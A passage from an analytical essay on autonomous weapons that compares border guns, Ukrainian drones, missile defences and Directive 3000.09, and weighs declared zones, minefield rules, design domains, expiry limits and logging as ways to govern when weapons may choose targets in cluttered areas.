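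Neither border is empty. A South Korean farming village lies inside the demilitarized zone, and Palestinians have farmed and protested near the Gaza fence. Even when no civilians are present, a person walking south in Korea may be a soldier trying to defect, as several have done. A target profile for "person crossing the zone" would match an infiltrator and a defector equally well, and a clearer camera image wouldn't show the person's intent.

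But we can't conclude from the guns that armies insist on human approval because the targets are people. Armies also give up little by keeping a person in control, because the operator has plenty of time. Someone running at five metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover a kilometre, so the operator can look, issue a warning and wait for a response.

A gun that needs a remote operator to fire depends on its communications link. During the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable remote-controlled guns and cameras along the Gaza fence. A gun that could fire without its operator might have been harder to disable. It would also have kept applying its target profile to anyone who crossed the fence, even after the operators could no longer see them.

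### Drones at the Ukrainian front

Jamming creates the same temptation in Ukraine. Both armies attack soldiers and vehicles with small drones that pilots steer by video link. The link often fails near the target because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind a building or hill. One remedy is to let software fly the last part of the attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues call this "last mile targeting" in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and apply the term to weapons that have only limited autonomy or have lost contact with their operators.

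Developers usually describe a system in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone tracks that patch of the image until it hits. This is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person has chosen the target, but it still removes the chance to call off the attack. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from the target takes another 20 seconds to reach it. In that time a person walking at a normal pace covers 30 metres, enough to reach the marked vehicle from a nearby house.

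Small changes to the software can turn this into autonomous selection. Suppose smoke hides the marked truck for two seconds. When the image clears, the software might attack only if it recognizes the same truck, or it might attack anything it classifies as a truck. In the second case it has chosen a new target, one the pilot didn't approve. A cautious designer could make the drone crash harmlessly if it lost its target, but more attacks would fail.

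Public evidence on what the two armies do is poor. Neither publishes records of how often software selects a target or what approval its crews must obtain. Wood and colleagues warn that many details of new military systems are secret, so discussing them sometimes takes educated guesswork. Claims that a human approves every strike often come from people who are selling or defending a system, as do claims that drones already hunt by themselves. Some crews have connected the drone to its pilot with a long optical fibre, which an enemy can't jam, so losing the radio link doesn't make autonomy unavoidable.

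The evidence about civilians is stronger. People still live in towns within range of the drones, and others travel through them to evacuate relatives or deliver supplies. United Nations human rights monitors reported in 2025 that short-range drones had become one of the main causes of civilian casualties near the front. That May, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson.

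In the Kherson attacks, people chose the victims while watching them through a camera, so the casualties aren't evidence about the error rate of autonomous guidance. They show that human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it intends to follow the law, and that a front line under constant attack is not empty.

Vehicles are a particular problem because soldiers on both sides drive the same kinds of cars, vans and pickups as civilians. A target profile limited to tanks would be much safer for civilians, but less useful to an army because there are fewer tanks to attack.

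Confining a drone to an area that most residents have left would help only while they stayed away. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this approach "boxed autonomy", in which a person sets the target type, the period and the boundaries, and the weapon acts alone within them. They note that the conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon may no longer hold if civilians enter the box. In a half-evacuated town, one person returning to feed animals is enough for this to happen. Whatever the legal effect of declaring the area closed, the drone's camera would record only a person or a car.

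### Clutter, target type or harm?

| Weapon and use | Clutter | Target | Who or what picks the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-RAM and Iron Dome | High | Shells, rockets | The system, with a crew supervising |
| Trophy in a town | High | Grenades, missiles | The system |
| Brimstone salvo at Sebha | Probably low for each target | Armoured vehicles | Missiles, within a formation people had found |
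| Brimstone in Afghanistan and Libyan towns | High | Vehicles, buildings, people | A person |
| Border sentry guns | Low | People | A person, by remote control |
| Drones with final guidance in Ukraine | Varied | Vehicles, people | Usually a person, as far as is known |

Across these cases, acceptance varies most with the type of target. The two groups of weapons with the most freedom to choose their own targets both attack projectiles, and both work in cluttered places. The sentry guns face the least clutter, yet a person still decides when they fire. Anyone who accepts Iron Dome or Trophy has to reject the claim that autonomy is acceptable only where clutter is low.

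The harm from a single mistake explains the difference in autonomy less well. A wrong burst from a border gun would probably kill one or two people, while a wrong interception over a city could bring down an airliner with 150 people aboard, yet the interceptors have more autonomy. Expected harm is a better explanation because it also depends on how rarely an airliner matches the profile of a falling rocket. That rarity comes from the type of target, so it is hard to separate the effect of expected harm from that of target type.

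Speed is just as hard to rule out, because projectiles leave almost no time for a person to decide, while people and trucks usually leave several minutes. The best test for separating speed from target type would be a slow target with nobody aboard, such as an uncrewed supply vehicle on a public road. If armies insisted on human approval before attacking it, that would suggest they care about time to decide or about resemblance to civilian vehicles. If they didn't, the absence of people inside would look more important.

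Clutter still matters when the target stays the same. The tank in the Libyan alleyway and the armour at Sebha belonged to the same army, and both were legitimate targets for the same missile. The RAF had a person mark the tank with a laser but let the radar pick out the armour at Sebha.

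## Who decides that an environment qualifies, and for how long?

In 2011 somebody judged that Brimstone's radar could pick out its own targets near Sebha, while a person had to mark the tank in the alleyway. A commander in the field usually makes this kind of judgement. Lawyers, testers and senior officials approve a type of weapon for a general kind of environment, often years earlier, and they can't know how many boats or trucks will be in a particular place when the weapon is used.

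The United States has probably published the most detailed rules on approving autonomous weapons. They cover how a weapon should perform in its intended environment, but contain very little on who checks that the real environment matches the intended one.

### Six decisions about one missile

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules for a missile that searches a patch of sea for fast attack boats and selects which one to hit.

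Military lawyers review the missile before development and again before the navy puts it into service. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member countries to determine whether the law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined, but its directive also requires legal reviews. The lawyers might find the missile lawful in the open ocean but unlawful in a harbour mouth. However, they are judging a planned use and can't tell where a crew will eventually fire it.

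Testers measure how often the missile recognises attack boats and how often it mistakes something else for one. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the missile before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that its design and the plans for using it account for risks to non-targets.

After that, the combatant commander, who runs American forces in a region, is responsible for keeping the missile's use consistent with its testing and approval. A local commander, such as a ship's captain, decides whether to launch it, and an operator may be able to call it off.

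| Decision | Who makes it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | The planned use can be lawful | Whether a particular launch is lawful |
| Testing | Testers | Error rates in the conditions they tried | Error rates in other conditions |
| Senior approval | Three senior officials | Design, tests and plans suit the intended environment | Whether a given place matches that environment |
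| Regional permission | Combatant commander | The missile has a role in the region, under set rules | What is in the area at a given hour |
| Activation | Local commander | The area seems clear enough now | What arrives afterwards |
| Supervision | Operator | Nothing on the display calls for a stop | What the sensors miss |

Testers estimate the false-declaration rate f, and the local commander estimates the clutter ratio r, usually roughly. The share of wrong engagements depends on the product of f and r, but the directive doesn't require anyone to calculate that product for a particular place.

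### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic operational environments, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. This standard is demanding for a weapon meant for towns, but a realistic test of a missile meant for the open ocean might include hardly any civilian boats. So the more a navy relies on the sea being empty, the less it will learn from its tests about how the missile behaves when civilian boats are present.

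The weapon also has to complete its attack within limits on time, area and other environmental conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum for any of these limits, so the same clause would cover a five-minute search of 20 square kilometres or a five-hour search of 2,000 if the commander intended it.

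Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. None of these conditions concerns clutter. A ship's close-in gun is exempt in a busy strait as well as in mid-ocean, and Patriot batteries defending a base would probably be exempt too, even though Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The missile for use against attack boats would need the full review even if its makers meant it only for the emptiest part of the Pacific.

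Emptiness does affect how the directive classifies some weapons. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the chosen targets in view. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, so a low-clutter patch of sea can help exempt a missile from it. The directive sets no minimum for that probability.

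In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive one or both of the senior reviews, as Breaking Defense noted when the directive came out. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that these duties were carried out properly. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

The directive also gives no figure for the acceptable level of risk. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". One under secretary oversees research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

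### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Pentagon seems to have missed the 3 September deadline, at least in public. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. No public sign of it had emerged by early December, though an unpublished version may exist. The only public rules on environments and testing are still those of 2023.

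The memorandum could lead to looser or stricter rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing. Its definition of robustness is particularly relevant to clutter, because a robust system must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this would require testers to try the open-ocean missile near a harbour. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods for military AI within 120 days, but calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

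Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area and can be stopped, and warned that weakening it could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights.

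Gallego asked six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire and what would protect civilians in host countries, and wanted answers by 26 June. He was objecting to an unpublished text, so his letter is better read as a warning about haste than as criticism of a particular change. He didn't ask who would judge whether an area was clear enough, although that judgement affects both harms he feared.

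NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that Gallego had received no reply. A defence official told the outlet that under Directive 3000.09 a human had always been in the loop. That overstates the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. His point is reasonable, but a reliable weapon can still do harm in an area a commander has wrongly judged empty.

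The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It had not reached a vote when NOTUS wrote about it.

### Faster approvals and more local choice

Other Pentagon documents suggest that approvals will become quicker. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need, and officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Once a system has passed a safety review for one "use case", the services can't review it again for that use unless a significant change has made it riskier.

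The memo does not change the rules on operational use, and it is fair to count delay as a risk, since slow approval can leave a base undefended. But the term "use case" is a problem because defending a base against small drones could be one use case whether the base is in a desert or beside an airport. If reviewers leave the surroundings out of the description, an approval based on the desert will also apply to the airport.

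Hegseth has also begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, regional commanders will have more freedom to choose their own mix of systems, and the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which ones to buy in bulk. These commanders know their waters better than an office in Washington does, but combat results are better evidence of a weapon's detection rate than of its false-declaration rate, because crews count the targets they hit and seldom count the fishing boats a weapon correctly ignored.

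### Britain's standard

British policy relies more openly on context. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI, uses the standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The ministry's wider policy calls for human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that wording, unlike the American exemptions, the environment is relevant to how much a person has to do. But a captain can't work out from it how much oversight a strait with fifty fishing boats requires.

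The American directive covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI, apart from a few categories such as mines. JSP 936 covers AI, so an older gun that follows simple fixed rules may fall outside it. Britain must still review any new weapon, because it has joined the First Additional Protocol. Neither policy's standard gives commanders a limit on how old an assessment of the area can be.

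### One approval, many places

An approval has to cover a fairly broad class of environment, or officials would need to issue a new one for every voyage. But conditions within a broad class can differ greatly. In the coastal waters that Paolo and colleagues studied, half of all vessel activity was in fewer than 3% of the grid cells, so those cells averaged more than thirty times as much activity as the rest. An approval for "coastal waters" based on average traffic would be far too strict for most of the area and far too loose for the part where navies are most likely to meet merchant ships.

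Changes within one place are harder still. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its *intended* operational environment differs substantially from the approved one. A fishing fleet that arrives overnight changes the actual environment but not the intended one, so it triggers no review. The combatant commander still has to use the weapon consistently with its approval, so somebody in the field has to notice the boats and decide that they matter.

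Before approving a weapon for use, senior officials must also confirm that somebody will monitor changes in its environment. In practice, this monitoring may not always be arranged. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. For three of the ten, officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is only weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because the projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as targeting systems, and some were at an early stage.

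The local commander should arguably make the final judgement because they have the most current information. But the commander often wants to use the weapon. A captain who expects an attack has a strong reason to see the area as clear, because being wrong about a fishing boat mostly endangers other people, while leaving the gun off endangers the crew. Expectations can also bias a crew towards seeing too little danger, as when the Stark's crew became less alert after months of harmless flights.

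Commanders increasingly rely on software to estimate whether an area is empty. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If it did, reviewers would have to examine the display commanders use to make that judgment, as well as the missile.

### Declared zones

A government can try to make an area qualify by telling everyone to stay out, as Britain did in the Falklands War of 1982. From 12 April it applied a maritime exclusion zone to Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries within 200 nautical miles of the islands, an area of about 430,000 square kilometres. On 30 April this became a total exclusion zone, in which Britain said it would regard any ship or aircraft without its permission, military or civil, as supporting the Argentine occupation and therefore as hostile.

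Such a warning can save lives, because most captains will go round a war zone if they can, but it doesn't change a ship's legal status. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts published in 1994, holds that a country has the same duties under the law of war inside a zone as outside it, and that a zone should be no larger and last no longer than military necessity strictly requires. A neutral freighter that enters by mistake is still a civilian object, though its presence may give a warship a reason to look more closely.

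The Falklands zone was also a poor guide to who was a threat. On 9 May British jets attacked the Narwal, an Argentine trawler inside the zone, and one of its crew died. The trawler had an Argentine naval officer aboard and was gathering intelligence, which is a much better justification for the attack than its position. The cruiser General Belgrano was outside the zone when a British submarine sank it on 2 May, killing 323 people. As an enemy warship, it was a lawful target in either place. Many people thought the attack was unfair, partly because the zone had seemed to mean that ships outside it were safe. But Britain had warned Argentina on 23 April that it might respond to threats anywhere.

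The South Atlantic still had civilian traffic. In April, on the way south, the British carrier group nearly fired at an aircraft it took for an Argentine Boeing 707 that had been shadowing the ships. Its commander, Admiral Sandy Woodward, wrote in his memoirs that he first had his staff check whether the track fitted an airline route. The track lay on a line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro, and the aircraft was a Brazilian airliner. In June, Argentine aircraft bombed the Hercules, a neutral tanker, hundreds of miles from the islands and outside the zones either side had declared.

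A declared zone can increase the number of wrong engagements if a commander makes presence in the zone part of the target profile. Suppose 20 civilian boats a day cross an area where a weapon with a false-declaration rate of 0.01 is active. On average, it will attack one every five days. If announcing a zone keeps 19 of the 20 away and the target profile stays the same, wrong engagements fall to one every hundred days. But if the commander sets the weapon to treat any boat inside as hostile, the false-declaration rate rises to 1, and the weapon attacks a civilian boat every day. The boats that still enter are likely to be those that missed the announcement, such as small craft without radios.

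### Marked, monitored and fenced minefields

Governments have agreed on much firmer conditions for one simple autonomous weapon, the anti-personnel mine. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 rules on mines under the same UN weapons convention as the Geneva talks, lets its parties use long-lasting anti-personnel mines only if they keep civilians out. The party that lays the mines must mark the edge of the minefield with signs visible to anyone about to enter, fence the area or protect it in some other way, and have its troops monitor it. Before leaving, it must clear the mines or hand the area to another country's forces that accept the same duties.

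These rules require somebody to keep civilians out of the area for as long as the weapon is active, rather than relying on a forecast that they will stay away. The duty ends only when the mines are gone or enemy action forces the troops out, and it resumes if the troops regain control. The protocol also requires records of where the mines are. The drafters evidently expected the protection to deteriorate, because they included a duty to stop people from removing or damaging fences and signs.

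The protocol also sets time limits. Troops may use directional mines, which throw fragments in one direction, without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if they stay right beside the mines and watch the area to keep civilians out. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that disables it, so that no more than one in a thousand of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days.

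A navy can't fence the open sea, and keeping everyone out of the thousands of square kilometres that a missile searches would take far too many patrol boats. The model is easier to apply to a border gun or a small minefield close to shore. But it shows that governments can accept specific numbers and continuing duties when they want to. Most governments later banned anti-personnel mines completely, so they evidently thought that even these conditions didn't protect enough people.

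### Operational design domains

Automated driving has a similar problem, since a system that is safe on a motorway may be dangerous in a town. Engineers therefore specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. These can include road type, speed, weather and time of day.

UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020, applies this idea to cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision. The driver can switch the system on only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Regulators therefore made low clutter a condition of autonomy, and they defined it by features that can be checked on a map instead of by the driver's opinion that the road looks quiet. When the car is about to leave these conditions, it must alert the driver to take over. If the driver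 hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car can begin to stop. It also records when the system was on and when it requested a takeover.

A weapon could have an equivalent document listing the sea states, distances from land, traffic levels and types of non-target for which testers had measured its error rates. A commander who activated it outside those conditions would knowingly be using an untested weapon. Such a list would be more precise than approval for "open ocean", and it would turn the directive's broad reference to an intended environment into conditions an inspector could check.

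The comparison with cars has limits, because other drivers don't usually try to make a car's software misidentify a road as a motorway, but an enemy may well try to change what a weapon's sensors detect. A car can stop when its software is uncertain, but if a ship's gun stops during a missile attack, the ship may sink. A weapon may also fail to detect that it has left its domain. If its software misidentifies fishing boats as attack craft, it will report an area full of targets instead of clutter.

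### Expiry and automatic reversion

An assessment of an area could expire after a fixed time, as the exception for directional mines does. A fast boat can cross 15 kilometres in about 16 minutes, so the right length depends on how the ship keeps watch. A working radar keeps renewing the assessment, so the limit matters most when the radar fails or when another ship that was sharing its data leaves.

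A weapon that nobody watches needs a limit based on past traffic. If boats arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the navy accepts a probability q that at least one will appear, the longest period is

T = −ln(1 − q) / λ

With one boat a day and an acceptable chance q of 1%, T is about 14 minutes. Raising q to 10% extends T to about two and a half hours. No plausible q would justify leaving such a weapon in that water for a month, unless its target profile excluded the boats.

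A time limit on automatic operation could have reduced the danger that Patriot batteries posed to friendly aircraft in 2003. The batteries engaged nine missiles in 30 days, so most of that danger came in hours when no missile was on its way. If each battery had used its largely automatic protocol only for an hour around each of those engagements, and coalition flights had been spread evenly over the month, about 500 of the 41,000 sorties would have taken place during automatic operation. False alarms would have raised that number, and the crews would have needed enough warning to switch over before the first missile arrived.

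Automatic reversion goes further than expiry, because the weapon goes back to requiring human approval whenever conditions change. The trigger could be time, position, rough seas, a lost data link or an unexpected number of contacts. Counting contacts is useful because the software doesn't have to identify them. If a captain expects two boats an hour and ten appear, a person should look, whether the cause is a fishing fleet or an attack.

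Returning control to a person works badly against missiles. In the ten seconds that Regulation 157 gives a driver to take over, an Exocet covers about 1.7 miles, which is farther than the range at which the Phalanx could destroy one in 1987. An enemy could also force the change by sending a few boats just before an attack. A better rule for a ship's gun might let it keep firing automatically at objects that resemble only missiles, but require a person's approval for anything slower. The need for speed doesn't justify automatic attacks by the missile that hunts boats, because a person usually has minutes to decide.

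### Independent sign-off, speed and secrecy

Rules could also require someone other than the commander who wants to fire to agree that an area qualifies. Militaries object that this would be too slow. The Pentagon argues more broadly in its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report.

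The need for speed is a strong argument against asking headquarters about each shot, but a weaker one against checking the area in advance. Much of the relevant information changes slowly, including the usual traffic by season and hour, the smallest boat the ship's radar can detect, and the local ferries that fit the target profile. An officer outside the ship's chain of command could approve that part of the assessment before a patrol and set when the approval expires. The captain would then decide only whether current conditions still matched the assessment, which the crew has to monitor anyway.

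Independent sign-off adds little if the second person relies on the first person's information. The captain of the Vincennes told his superiors what he planned to do, but they depended largely on his ship's description of the aircraft. A useful reviewer would need separate data, such as airline schedules, satellite images or another ship's radar. Each officer may also assume the other has checked properly. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, so approval from headquarters should not relieve the captain of that duty.

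Logging is the cheapest of these measures and probably the easiest to defend. Without the Aegis recordings from the Vincennes, investigators might have believed the airliner was descending. A log of the assessment would show what area the commander thought was clear, when, and on what evidence. An honest record would often protect captains as well as expose carelessness, because lawyers generally judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

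The Senate's draft bill would require incidents to be reported to Congress, but estimating an error rate also requires logs of the hours without incidents. The counter-drone memo already requires a signed explanation whenever an official rejects a request to use a system. The Pentagon could also ask for a signed explanation when a commander declares an area clear.

The other common objection, secrecy, has some force because an enemy that knew the traffic limit or the expiry time could plan around it. That justifies delaying publication of the logs, but not doing without them. Inspectors with security clearance could examine them within days, and the military could release totals years later. At present, outsiders can't check even the earlier steps. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about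 which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews.
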